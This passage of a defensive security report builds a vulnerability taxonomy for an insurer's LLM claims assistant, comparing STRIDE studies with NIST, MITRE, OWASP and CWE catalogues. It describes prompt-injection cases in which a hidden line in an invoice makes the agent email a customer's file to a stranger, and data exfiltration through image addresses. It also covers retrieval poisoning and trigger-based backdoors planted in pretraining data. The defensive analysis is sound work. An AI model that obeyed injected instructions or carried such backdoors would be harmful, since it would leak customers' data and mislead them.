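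*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) adapts the six STRIDE categories to LLMs. Tampering, for instance, covers fine-tuning data, retrieved documents and the model's inputs and outputs. The paper's tables also show why STRIDE is better for finding threats than for classifying them. One entry, an e-mail with a hidden instruction that makes an agent run harmful code, falls under four of the six categories, so classifying threats this way would again lead to double counting.

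### How many threats people miss

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, and two security experts compared the teams' reports with the threats that actually applied. Average precision was 0.81, so about four in five of the threats a team reported were correct. Average recall was only 0.36, so the teams found little more than a third of the threats that applied.

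On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. The number of correct threats per team ranged from 8 to 53. Finding one took about 33 minutes, excluding documentation, and teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and apparently didn't realise how much they had missed. In the third year, when four teams analysed a version with login and permission checks, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31.

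STRIDE also has a variant that examines pairs of interacting components. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested it against the version that examines one component at a time. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports that this experiment had 110 students and that precision was 0.62 for single components and 0.58 for pairs. The difference in precision was not statistically significant, but the difference in recall was. The replication had 45 students, most working in teams of two, analyse a home monitoring system. Precision fell to 0.40 for single components and 0.43 for pairs, partly because some teams listed threats without describing them, which counted as errors. The replication did not measure recall.

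Practitioners seem to make fewer outright errors. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats, in two industrial cases. One team using STRIDE listed 27 threats, and none was wrong, but 15 had too little detail to assess. One team using eSTRIDE listed 13, all correct. The two methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but eSTRIDE users found twice as many high-priority ones.

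All these experiments concern ordinary software, and most of the methods and results predate LLM applications. Newer work that involves LLMs measures other things. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment in which an LLM helps people judge whether threats are real, rather than being the system under analysis. Moia and colleagues apply STRIDE to four LLM deployments themselves, without testing how well other analysts would do. Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, checked a list of seven system assets against a real model, Mistral Small 3.1, and found six fully represented, but did not test how many threats a company's own staff would find with the list.

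The insurer can't assume that its staff would also find 36% of the threats, but it has no good reason to expect much better from beginners working on a less familiar kind of system. Adding a second, independent team would uncover more threats. If each team found 36% and their finds overlapped only by chance, together they would find about 59% (1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.59). In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both teams would tend to find the same obvious threats.

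### The model as a possible attacker

Some of the missed threats will come from trusting the wrong component. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a post for the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends treating the assistant as an attacker. On that advice, a tester who hears that only the assistant can use the insurer's tool connection would still count the connection as exposed to an attacker.

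In this method, which nccdavid calls Models-As-Threat-Actors, a model can have three roles. It is an asset if it is worth stealing, as the insurer's adapter may be. It is a control if the company relies on it to enforce a rule, for example by instructing it never to reveal another customer's data. It is also a threat actor, because anyone who can get text into its input may be able to direct what it does. The analyst looks at everything the model can read, change or call, and asks what would happen if an attacker had the same access.

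The model should therefore have no access that the company would refuse an attacker, and should be able to do only what the current user may do. For the insurer, the tool connection should take the customer's identity from the login session, not from anything the model writes, and block access to every claim that belongs to someone else. Protection then no longer depends only on the model refusing such requests. nccdavid also discusses checks such as a second model that monitors the first, but considers them weak because they raise many false alarms and a determined attacker can get around them.

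Applied strictly, the rule would limit a model to receiving a user's text and returning an answer. nccdavid concedes that such a model has limited uses and proposes splitting the work between two models. One takes the user's requests and can call tools, and the other reads untrusted documents and can't call any. The first model never reads the document. It inserts a placeholder where the document's summary should go, and ordinary code replaces the placeholder with the second model's text just before the user sees it.

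This would work well if a claims handler only wanted a summary of the invoice. It would work less well when the assistant has to decide whether the policy covers the repair, because the first model then needs information from the invoice. The insurer could let the second model pass on only a date and an amount in a fixed format. A garage could still falsify the amount, as it could on paper, but it would have very little room to insert an instruction.

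### Narrowing the list by type of deployment

A team that follows all these methods will collect threats that cannot occur in its own system. Moia and colleagues offer a way to remove them. They compiled 52 threats from 198 papers, six to the development of LLM systems and 46 to their operation, and noted which uses of an LLM each threat affects. They describe a deployment by its stage, its use and seven design choices: where the training data comes from, where the system runs, whose software libraries it uses, whether users share the model, how prompts arrive, what resources the model can access, and whether the model keeps learning from use.

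In the table by Moia and colleagues, 42 of the 46 operational threats apply to chatbots and 32 to agents. They also write that an agent inherits the threats of whatever method people use to talk to it. The claims assistant is an agent with a chat window, so filtering by type of use leaves all 46 threats on its list.

The design choices are more helpful. The insurer doesn't retrain the model on customers' ratings, so nobody can corrupt it by submitting false ones. It also doesn't use federated learning, in which many participants send updates to a shared model, so nobody can attack the model through false updates. The assistant takes no voice commands, so attackers can't use sounds that a speech recogniser would misread as instructions. For each threat it rules out, the insurer should record the design choice that justifies this. If the web team later adds a thumbs-up button and the developers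 use the ratings for training, the record will show which threat has returned.

Copying the list for the nearest published scenario would be riskier for the insurer. Moia and colleagues worked through four examples with STRIDE. Their table for a cloud application has 14 rows and their table for an agent has 11, although the agent also reads sensors and takes voice commands. Unlike the cloud table, the agent table has no separate row for an attacker who crashes the service, yet they write that applications and agents are much more susceptible to denial of service than ordinary chatbots. The agent table is shorter because of the example they chose to describe, so its length is not evidence that agents face fewer threats.

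### Thirty-six questions for the insurer

The insurer can check its own list using a grid that pairs each of the twelve components with confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (it works when people need it). This gives 12 × 3 = 36 questions, such as "How could someone change the past claims without permission?" The answers below are invented.

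| Component | Property | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | Integrity | A fraudster submits claims that teach the next adapter a false rule |
| Index of policy documents | Confidentiality | Not applicable: it holds only published policy wordings |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Confidentiality | Not applicable: its developer has published the parameters |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Confidentiality | Someone draws details of past claims out of the model by asking questions |
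| Hosted fallback model | Integrity | Not known: only the supplier can inspect it |
| Experiment-tracking software | Integrity | Someone with an engineer's password replaces the adapter |
| Web chat | Availability | A flood of long questions keeps the servers busy |
| Tool connection | Confidentiality | The model requests a stranger's claim |

"Not applicable" needs a reason that a colleague can check and a note of what would make it false. The reason given for the policy index holds until someone adds the internal guidelines for settling claims. The reason given for the open-weight model doesn't cover the adapter, which was trained on customers' files. "Unlikely" is not a sufficient reason, because the team ranks threats later. "The supplier handles that" is not sufficient either, so the integrity of the fallback model is marked "not known" and leads to a question for the supplier. The availability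 of the past claims is a borderline case. The assistant doesn't need them to answer a customer, but the insurer needs them to train the next adapter, so availability still applies even if the harm would be small.

Written reasons also guard against misreading the system's assumptions. Scandariato and colleagues observed that many of the incorrect threats in their study came from teams that had made this mistake and, for example, listed attacks on logs that the system did not keep. The same mistake could lead the insurer's team to dismiss a real threat.

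The grid has no column for repudiation. If the insurer keeps no record of the model's requests to the tool connection, it may be unable to find out why a file went to a stranger. Moia and colleagues include missing logs in all four of their STRIDE tables. The insurer can cover repudiation by adding one question about the whole pipeline.

### Attacks that pass through several components

All 36 answers in the grid can also be satisfactory and still miss the invoice with the hidden line, which caused a customer's file to go to a stranger. Every component passed its own check. The upload is exactly the file that the customer sent, and the orchestration library correctly put it in the model's input. The model's parameters are unchanged, and only the model can call the tool connection. The e-mail system delivered the message to the address it received.

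Treating the model as an attacker would show that the answer about the tool connection is inadequate. Checking components in pairs might also show this, but the invoice passes through more than two components, and each handover looks normal on its own. The insurer therefore needs to trace whole paths through the diagram, starting at each input that outsiders can write to and ending at each output that can do harm.

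Outsiders can influence the insurer's web chat, uploads and past claims. Pairing these three inputs with the three most important outputs, which are the answer to the customer, the claim lookup and the e-mail, gives nine paths. For each path, the team asks where the pipeline checks whose text it is acting on and whether that person is allowed to cause the result. The paths from past claims are the easiest to overlook because a fraudulent claim has to enter the training data and shape the next adapter before it can affect an answer. Months may pass between the attack and the harm, and by then different people may be responsible for the components at each end of the path.

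## Starting from published catalogues

The insurer can take some of its categories from catalogues that several organisations have published of what can go wrong with AI systems. The catalogues differ in what they list. The insurer's records have separate fields for the weakness, the component, the attack and the harm, and a catalogue of attacks can supply values for the attack field but may not help a developer work out what to repair. Before borrowing from a catalogue, the insurer needs to know what kind of thing it lists, how its makers chose the entries and what they left out.

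### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI, drawing on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. Every entry is an attack, and they classify each by five properties: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attacker acts, the attacker's goal, the attacker's access and abilities, and how much the attacker knows about how the system learns.

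The first property separates predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A program that estimates whether a claim is fraudulent would be predictive. The claims assistant is generative, so the insurer needs the second half of the index:

| Group | Attacks listed | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations | 3 | Data poisoning |
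| Integrity violations | 6 | Misaligned outputs |
| Privacy compromises | 9 | Prompt extraction |
| Misuse violations | 1 | Prompt injection |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 | Model poisoning |

The first four groups describe what the attacker achieves, and the fifth describes how the attacker gets in. The counts add up to 20, but there are only 13 different attacks, because some serve several goals. Prompt injection appears in four groups and indirect prompt injection in three. Each keeps its number wherever it appears (NISTAML.018 and NISTAML.015), so a company that counts by number doesn't count the same attack twice. In the half on predictive AI, however, "model poisoning" has three numbers, one for each group it belongs to, so a search for one would miss the other two.

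The invoice with the hidden line fits NISTAML.015, under privacy compromises. It could also go under NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources", because the attacker used the model to reach the claims records. Neither entry identifies the missing check in the tool connection. The taxonomy includes ways to reduce the damage from each kind of attack, and Vassilev and colleagues discuss the limits of the common methods. The insurer's developers still have to work out which part of their system to change.

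Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccurate answers. They focus on attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data, so the index has no entry for a flaw like the one in Langflow, where a server ran code sent by anyone. They acknowledge that weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure can affect how much harm an attack does. They describe their terminology as a starting point and do not claim it is complete.

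### The 2026 draft

The 2025 edition has less than a page on the security of agents. NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agents and defences against them, and it has a new index for those attacks alone. This should help the insurer, whose most serious known flaws are in the tool connection.

The 2026 draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI". Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but NIST seems to mean the same systems as before, because the draft's summary is almost identical to that of the 2025 edition apart from the new abbreviation. An employee who searches NIST's publications only for "AI" may miss the draft, and one who finds it may wrongly conclude that it doesn't apply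 to a claims assistant.

NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026 and may change entries afterwards. The insurer can already use the new index to look for overlooked attacks on agents, but it should record the 2025 numbers until the final version is out. Otherwise it may have to correct old records if an entry moves.

### MITRE's catalogues of techniques and weaknesses

MITRE maintains two catalogues that a company can use side by side. One of them, ATLAS, describes what attackers do to AI systems. Its main entries are techniques, such as prompt injection, grouped by tactic. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. ATLAS also includes case studies that follow an attack from one technique to the next.

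ATLAS helps describe the paths that the insurer traced through its pipeline. A fraudulent claim that enters the training data and changes the next adapter involves several techniques over several months, so a sequence of techniques describes it better than one label. The insurer could use ATLAS to fill in its attack field and plan tests. ATLAS is less useful for assigning repairs, because the same technique can succeed against different flaws.

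CWE, the catalogue of weakness types, is the closer match for the insurer's main entries. Several of its entries concern generative AI directly. CWE-1434 covers insecure settings for running a model, such as one that makes its output too random. CWE-1427 covers the way a product builds its prompts, as described earlier. CWE-1426 covers products that use a model's output without adequately checking it. The insurer's tool connection has this last weakness because it sends a file to whatever e-mail address the model supplies. It also doesn't check whose claim the model requests, which is an ordinary authorisation weakness that CWE described long before language models were connected to claims systems.

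CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 are also very broad. Almost every LLM application mixes its developer's instructions with other people's text, so a company that used CWE-1427 without subdividing it might file most of its findings there. The insurer can keep the CWE number for outside reference and subdivide the entry by what its developers would have to change to fix each finding.

### OWASP's ten risks for LLM applications

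The best-known list for LLM applications comes from OWASP, which released a new edition in early August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes it as a guide to the most critical risks, and hundreds of specialists contributed to it. They ranked the entries by vote and checked the vote against recorded incidents.

News reports disagree about the resulting order. The table below follows Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing software. SC Media gives the same order in an article produced with OWASP's project, but Cyber Security News puts unbounded consumption tenth, its position in the previous edition. OWASP calls all ten entries risks, so the last column sorts them into the kinds of thing the insurer records.

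| Number | Entry | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Attack |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching people who should not have it | Harm |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the model needs | Weakness |
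| LLM04:2026 | Supply chain | Flawed or altered models, data, adapters and software from outside | Route of attack |
| LLM05:2026 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with data or models, including during fine-tuning | Attack |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded consumption | Use without limits, which can stop the service or run up its costs | Weakness |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | False or misleading output that seems credible enough to act on | Harm |
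| LLM08:2026 | Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of instructions, tool descriptions and other text that users should not see | Harm |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search by meaning on which RAG depends | Weakness |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper output handling | Passing the model's output to other software without adequate checks | Weakness |

The number includes the year because the same code can refer to different vulnerabilities in different years. LLM07 meant the leaking of a system's hidden instructions in 2025 and now means misinformation, so a record that contains only "LLM07" is ambiguous.

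The invoice falls under the first three entries. The hidden line is a prompt injection, the leaked file is a disclosure of sensitive information, and the tool connection has excessive agency. A company that used the ten entries as its categories would double-count events like this one, which the insurer is trying to avoid. OWASP wrote the list to draw attention to serious risks, so the overlap isn't a fault, and a developer can benefit from reading about one event under three headings.

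The entry on excessive agency is the most useful for the insurer because it divides the problem into parts that developers can repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists its three main causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The tool connection has all three. It can write to any e-mail address when it only needs to reach the customer, it can open every claim when it only needs the current one, and it sends files without anyone's approval. The insurer could give each cause a separate entry in its taxonomy, with its own repair.

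Other entries contain design rules that a tester can check. For hidden context exposure, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden text, and therefore to keep passwords out of it and not rely on it alone to enforce permissions. Improper output handling now includes chat windows that automatically load an image or other resource mentioned in the model's answer. An attacker could make the insurer's assistant write an image address that contains a claim number. When the customer's browser tried to load the image, it would send the number to the attacker's server, even if the customer clicked nothing.

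### Where OWASP's list for agents begins

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. According to Invicti, the 2026 list for LLM applications is the first to state the boundary between the two. The LLM list covers the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers the model as an actor that can use tools, keep information between sessions and affect other systems. OWASP says that neither list is enough alone, and the LLM list's entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption refer readers to the agentic list.

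This boundary works reasonably well for sorting systems, but not for sorting findings. The claims assistant's model is a component when it explains a policy and an actor when it sends an e-mail, sometimes within the same conversation. OWASP (2025) gives hidden prompts that made office assistants leak data as an example of "agent goal hijack", the first entry in the agentic list, and cites EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, as a case. The same flaw fits "prompt injection" in the other list, so OWASP's lists add two labels to the two it already had, command injection and "LLM Scope Violation".

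The insurer can use both lists to look for gaps and still record each vulnerability once. If it wants one OWASP label per vulnerability for its reports, it could use the agentic list when the harm required a tool call and the LLM list otherwise. The invoice would then go under agent goal hijack, and a false statement about flood cover that led to no tool call would go under misinformation.

### Taxonomies from Cisco, Microsoft and Google

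Companies that sell or build AI systems have published their own schemes. Cisco's taxonomy of December 2025 covers security and safety together. It starts from what an attacker wants to achieve, then lists techniques and their narrower variants. Combining the two subjects makes sense where the same method can cause both kinds of harm. A hidden instruction in an invoice could make an assistant leak a file or insult the customer, and the tester would need only one scheme to record either result.

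The combination works less well when there is no attacker. If the assistant insults a customer who asked a polite question, nobody had an objective, so the insurer would have to invent one or leave that level blank. Cisco's scheme therefore suits a team that attacks models to see what it can make them do. The insurer, which keeps quality defects in a separate register, could use Cisco's techniques in its attack field without adopting the whole scheme.

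Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agents also covers both subjects, but keeps them apart. It classifies each failure as either security or safety, and as either new with agents or already present in other AI systems. The second distinction is useful for planning. If a failure already existed, the insurer may have a test for it from an older chatbot and only need to check what changes when the model can call tools. The distinction is less useful as a permanent category, because "new" describes the state of the field when Microsoft wrote the taxonomy.

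Google's risk map, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), is organised around a diagram of how a company builds and uses an AI system. The map shows where each risk enters, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it, which can be three different places. A fraudster's false claim enters the insurer's pipeline through past claims, becomes visible in an answer months later, and is easiest to stop when staff select examples for fine-tuning. A single component field can't record all three places, so the insurer needs its rule that the field names the place of the repair.

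| Catalogue | What its entries are | How it is organised | Main gap for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks | Type of AI, then mostly the attacker's goal | Ordinary software flaws and accidental failures |
| NIST's 2026 draft | Attacks, with a separate index for agents | Similar properties to the 2025 edition | Entries may still change |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Attackers' immediate aims | Which flaw to repair |
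| CWE | Weaknesses | From abstract types to specific ones | Detail on generative AI |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | A mixture of attacks, harms and weaknesses | Rank | Rules for placing a finding once |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Risks of models that act | Rank | Applications whose model takes no actions |
| Cisco | Attackers' objectives and techniques | From objective to technique to variant | Failures without an attacker |
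| Microsoft | Failures of agents | Security or safety, and new or existing | Components without an agent |
| Google SAIF | Risks | Place in the pipeline | The insurer's own parts and connections |

CWE and the causes of excessive agency cover much of the weakness field, and NIST and ATLAS cover most of the attack field, but no catalogue in the table provides everything the insurer needs.

### Mapping one entry to another

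A mapping records how an entry in one scheme relates to an entry in another. The insurer needs mappings because a customer may ask whether it has tested for OWASP's ten risks, and an outside tester may report findings by NIST number. To make a mapping, the insurer first writes down what its own entry includes and excludes, in a sentence or two. It then searches the other catalogue by meaning, since two entries with the same name can cover different things.

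The mapper then tries to think of findings that would separate the two entries. Three questions are enough:

| Could a finding fit both entries? | Could one fit only the insurer's? | Could one fit only the published entry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Not needed | No match |
| Yes | No | No | Exact match |
| Yes | No | Yes | The published entry is broader |
| Yes | Yes | No | The published entry is narrower |
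| Yes | Yes | Yes | The entries overlap |

Many mapping tables have no place for the last result, and people then choose "broader" or "narrower" because nothing else is available. In these invented examples from the insurer's records, the result describes the published entry:

| Insurer's entry | Published entry | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a customer's claim was among the training examples | NISTAML.033, membership inference | Exact | Both describe the same attack |
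| Tampering with training examples | NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning | Narrower | A backdoor takes effect only when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears |
| No check that the claim belongs to this customer | LLM03:2026, excessive agency | Broader | OWASP also includes unnecessary tools and actions without approval |
| Hidden instructions in a customer's upload | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection | Overlap | See below |
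| Experiment-tracking software open to the whole company | NIST's index for generative AI | No match | The index lists attacks on AI, not open internal software |

The two entries in the fourth row overlap, which is easy to miss without looking for counterexamples. NIST's entry seems broader because indirect prompt injection can also arrive through a web page or a stored document. But the insurer's entry also covers a customer who writes a hidden line in their own invoice. A tester could reasonably call this direct injection, since the customer is addressing the model themselves, so it arguably falls outside NIST's entry.

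The mapper should also map weaknesses to CWE and attacks to NIST or ATLAS, so that each field is compared with entries of the same kind. A weakness that a developer finds by reading code may have no attack associated with it yet, so mapping the weakness field to NIST's attacks would leave meaningless gaps. The mapper needs to divide OWASP's ten entries among the fields before mapping them.

Each mapping should include the version of the other catalogue, the date, the reason and one example of a finding that fits. A colleague can then dispute the reason without repeating the work.

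### When to create a new entry

A published entry can be missing from the insurer's taxonomy without leaving a gap. The insurer may have ruled it out because of a design choice, or it may be a new attack on a weakness that is already listed. If researchers publish a way to hide instructions in a video's audio, the insurer can add an attack label and keep its existing weakness, because the repair to the tool connection is the same.

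The organisation should add a weakness when it has a real case and no existing entry leads to the right repair. The open experiment-tracking software is one such case, because none of the repairs on the list restricts access to training records.

A published category that is broader than the vulnerability can also justify a new entry. OWASP's excessive agency category (LLM03:2026) covers both a tool that can open any claim and an assistant that sends files without approval, but the first needs a permission check and the second needs a confirmation step. If different developers would make these fixes, the insurer should create two entries and map both to LLM03:2026. External reports can still use the single OWASP label.

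### Why a mapping does not prove equal coverage

OWASP has one entry for prompt injection (LLM01:2026), while NIST has separate entries for the direct (NISTAML.018) and indirect (NISTAML.015) kinds. A crosswalk, a table that maps entries between catalogues, could correctly link the OWASP entry to both.

Suppose the insurer's testers try 40 prompt injections, all typed into the web chat, and report that they have tested LLM01:2026. A compliance officer looks up the entry in the crosswalk and marks both NIST entries as tested. The crosswalk is correct, but nobody has uploaded an invoice with a hidden line. The mapping shows that the subjects are related, but not which parts of them the testers examined.

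OWASP's entry on prompt injection also covers cases that NIST's two entries leave out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's definition includes input from a legitimate user who means no harm. For example, a customer might upload a letter in which a garage writes "please disregard our previous instructions", meaning an earlier repair order, and the assistant might then ignore the insurer's rules. OWASP would count this as prompt injection, but NIST excludes failures without an attacker. A company that had tested everything in both NIST entries could therefore have missed part of OWASP's.

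Errors also grow when people combine mappings. Indirect injection maps to LLM01:2026, and LLM01:2026 maps to direct injection, so a program that follows the links would treat indirect and direct injection as the same. Combining two exact matches is safe, but after a broader match, someone has to check the next link against the original entry.

### OWASP's crosswalk

Ready-made mappings can save a company much of this work. The LLM Top 10 of 2026 has an appendix that maps its ten entries to nine other catalogues and standards and lists the version of each. According to Invicti's list, the nine include ATLAS, CWE and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks, so the insurer would have to compare LLM01:2026 with the two entries from that taxonomy itself or find a comparison elsewhere.

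In September, OWASP (2026) announced a larger resource, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, to help organisations connect OWASP's guidance with the security and compliance rules they already follow. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 outside catalogues and standards, including some from NIST and ISO, and the EU's AI Act. In this report's terms, the 51 are types of problem, not vulnerabilities in particular systems. They may overlap, as the LLM and agentic lists do, so 51 should not be read as a count of separate problems.

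The crosswalk is less useful for matching entries than for linking each vulnerability to controls, which are the measures a standard requires a company to take. For example, the insurer could look up excessive agency and find what a standard it already follows requires for access permissions. This can prevent duplicate work, because the permission check that protects the claims records may also satisfy an existing rule. But the table only lists requirements, so someone still has to confirm that the tool connection has the control and that the control stops the attack.

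Comparing 51 vulnerabilities with 25 documents means considering 1,275 combinations, even before choosing among the controls in each document. The insurer should check the rows it relies on. A language model could help draft more rows, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that models can invent categories that aren't in the catalogue. An ordinary program can catch invented categories by comparing every category number with the official list.

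A person has to judge whether a real entry is the right one. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends comparing answers on a sample of perhaps 20 to 30 items that covers all categories on both sides, and using a measure of agreement that allows for chance. A sample this small can expose a bad mapping, but it can't show that a good one is very good. If two people agreed on 80% of 25 rows, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way.

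### Adopting a catalogue or keeping one's own

A company could skip most of this work by adopting a published catalogue whole. It would have categories on the first day, new employees and outside testers might already know them, and it could compare its findings with published ones. For a small firm that has bought one chatbot and can't change its code, OWASP's ten entries may be enough. The firm mainly has to decide what to ask the supplier and which data to keep out of the chatbot, and it can do that without a detailed list of weaknesses.

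The insurer would lose more by adopting a published catalogue, because it trains an adapter, runs its own servers and has teams that can each repair different parts. A former employee's account that still works on the staff API is a vulnerability in its pipeline, but it doesn't fit naturally under any of OWASP's ten entries. CWE would cover it, but testers would have to choose among hundreds of weaknesses, most of which will never occur in the claims assistant. A company that adopts a ranked list also has to relabel its old records or keep two sets of labels whenever the publisher changes the entries.

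Keeping its own categories lets the insurer decide when they change, which protects its yearly comparisons. However, it then has to map those categories to the published catalogues. If it has 20 entries and maps them to four catalogues, it must make 80 checks, and repeat 20 of them when one catalogue has a new edition. Mapping to all 25 documents in OWASP's crosswalk would take 500 checks, and many of the resulting mappings would never be used.

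The insurer should therefore keep a short list of its own weaknesses, use CWE's names and numbers where they fit, and take its attack labels from NIST. It should also map the list to OWASP because customers and testers are likely to ask about it. Any other mapping can wait until someone needs it for a contract, an audit or a decision about what to test.

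## Entries for data and models

An entry in the insurer's taxonomy describes one weakness, in enough detail for two testers working independently to file the same finding under it. It has eight fields. The identifier is a number that the insurer never reuses, so that old records keep their meaning. The definition describes in a sentence or two what is wrong with the system. The scope lists what the entry includes and excludes, and where each excluded finding belongs. The affected components are the parts of the pipeline in which the weakness can occur. The conditions for exploitation are everything that must be true for an attack to succeed, and the consequence is the harm that follows. The last two fields hold the evidence and the matching entries in published catalogues.

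The evidence field should separate laboratory demonstrations from recorded incidents. An experiment shows only that an attack can work under conditions the researchers chose. Some cases lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on AI systems "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions", but a researcher can demonstrate an attack on a live product that no criminal has used. If nobody has looked for incidents, the field should contain "not searched", because a colleague would take a blank to mean "none".

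### A full entry for the policy index

Anyone who can add text to the index of policy documents can influence what the assistant tells customers. The entry is named after this weakness because data poisoning is the attack that exploits it. The insurer's details are invented, but the research and the catalogue entries are real.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | W-01 |
| Definition | Retrieval store accepts unchecked text: the pipeline adds documents without confirming who wrote them and that they are the approved version |
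| Scope | Includes false policy wordings and planted documents that contain instructions to the model. Excludes customers' uploads (see the entry on untrusted text in prompts), doctored past claims (W-02) and correct documents that the model misreads (quality register) |
| Affected components | Index of policy documents |
| Conditions for exploitation | The attacker can get text into the index, for example with a product team member's password. The search selects that text for a customer's question. The model believes it over the genuine wording |
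| Consequence | The assistant misstates cover to every customer who asks the question, until someone removes the document |
| Evidence | Laboratory: Korn (2026). Incidents: none at the insurer, public records not searched |
| Mapped catalogue entries | CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity (broader). LLM05:2026 and LLM09:2026 (both overlap). Attack label: NISTAML.013, data poisoning |

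Each of the three conditions is a chance to stop the attack. Someone on the product team could read every document first to keep planted text out, but readers miss a lot. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with research experience in language processing judged 600 documents. They flagged 56.7% of the poisoned documents produced by an older method, but only 14.7% of those from a newer one. The insurer publishes the policies itself, so a better check is for the loading software to reject any file whose hash differs from that of the approved version.

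The second condition is that the search finds the planted text. *SilentRetrieval* reports that attacks succeeded less often as the collection grew, because more genuine passages competed with the planted ones. The insurer shouldn't count on this protection, because its index is tiny compared with research collections.

Whether the planted text then changes the model's answer depends heavily on how the pipeline uses retrieved text. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested four designs with the same model on 921 factual questions, planting one false document per question in a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. In the stronger of two attacks, the planted text also dismissed the correct answer as outdated. Among questions that each design had answered correctly without the planted text, this attack succeeded 81.9% of the time when the software searched once and gave the model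 ten passages, and 24.4% of the time when the model could write small programs to compare a larger body of text. A design in which ten copies of the model debate the answer gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even without poisoning, though Korn's version differed from the original design.

The insurer's orchestration library searches once, so the higher figure is more relevant. It is still not an estimate for the claims assistant, because Korn wrote each false document for a known question with a short factual answer, and real questions about cover are less predictable. Earlier attacks reached success rates above 90%, but in some of those experiments the researchers planted five documents per question and the software retrieved only five, so the model might have received only planted documents.

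Testers still need a rule for planted documents that contain instructions to the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places each attack at the first point in the pipeline where the attacker acts. By that rule, a document planted in the store counts as poisoning even if it contains instructions. The insurer can file such findings under W-01 and record both attack labels. This fits the insurer's rule of recording where the repair is made, since the repair is also at the store.

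The insurer may have to build much of the protection itself. In 42 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, the attack begins with tampering with stored knowledge, but only four of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting the store. Most of the others try to limit the damage later, after the software has found a tampered document or while the model is reading it.

### Poisoned pretraining data

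Much pretraining data comes from the public web, so an attacker can publish text and wait for a model's developer to collect it. The insurer downloaded its model and cannot inspect or correct that data. The taxonomy still needs an entry for this risk because it affects which model the insurer chooses and how much the insurer lets the model do.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained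 ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller models and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked on models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no less effective on the largest model, although that model had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

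The main limit of the study is that producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether the effect persists through the later training that turns the model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this behaviour slowly weakened with further training on clean data. They did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters.

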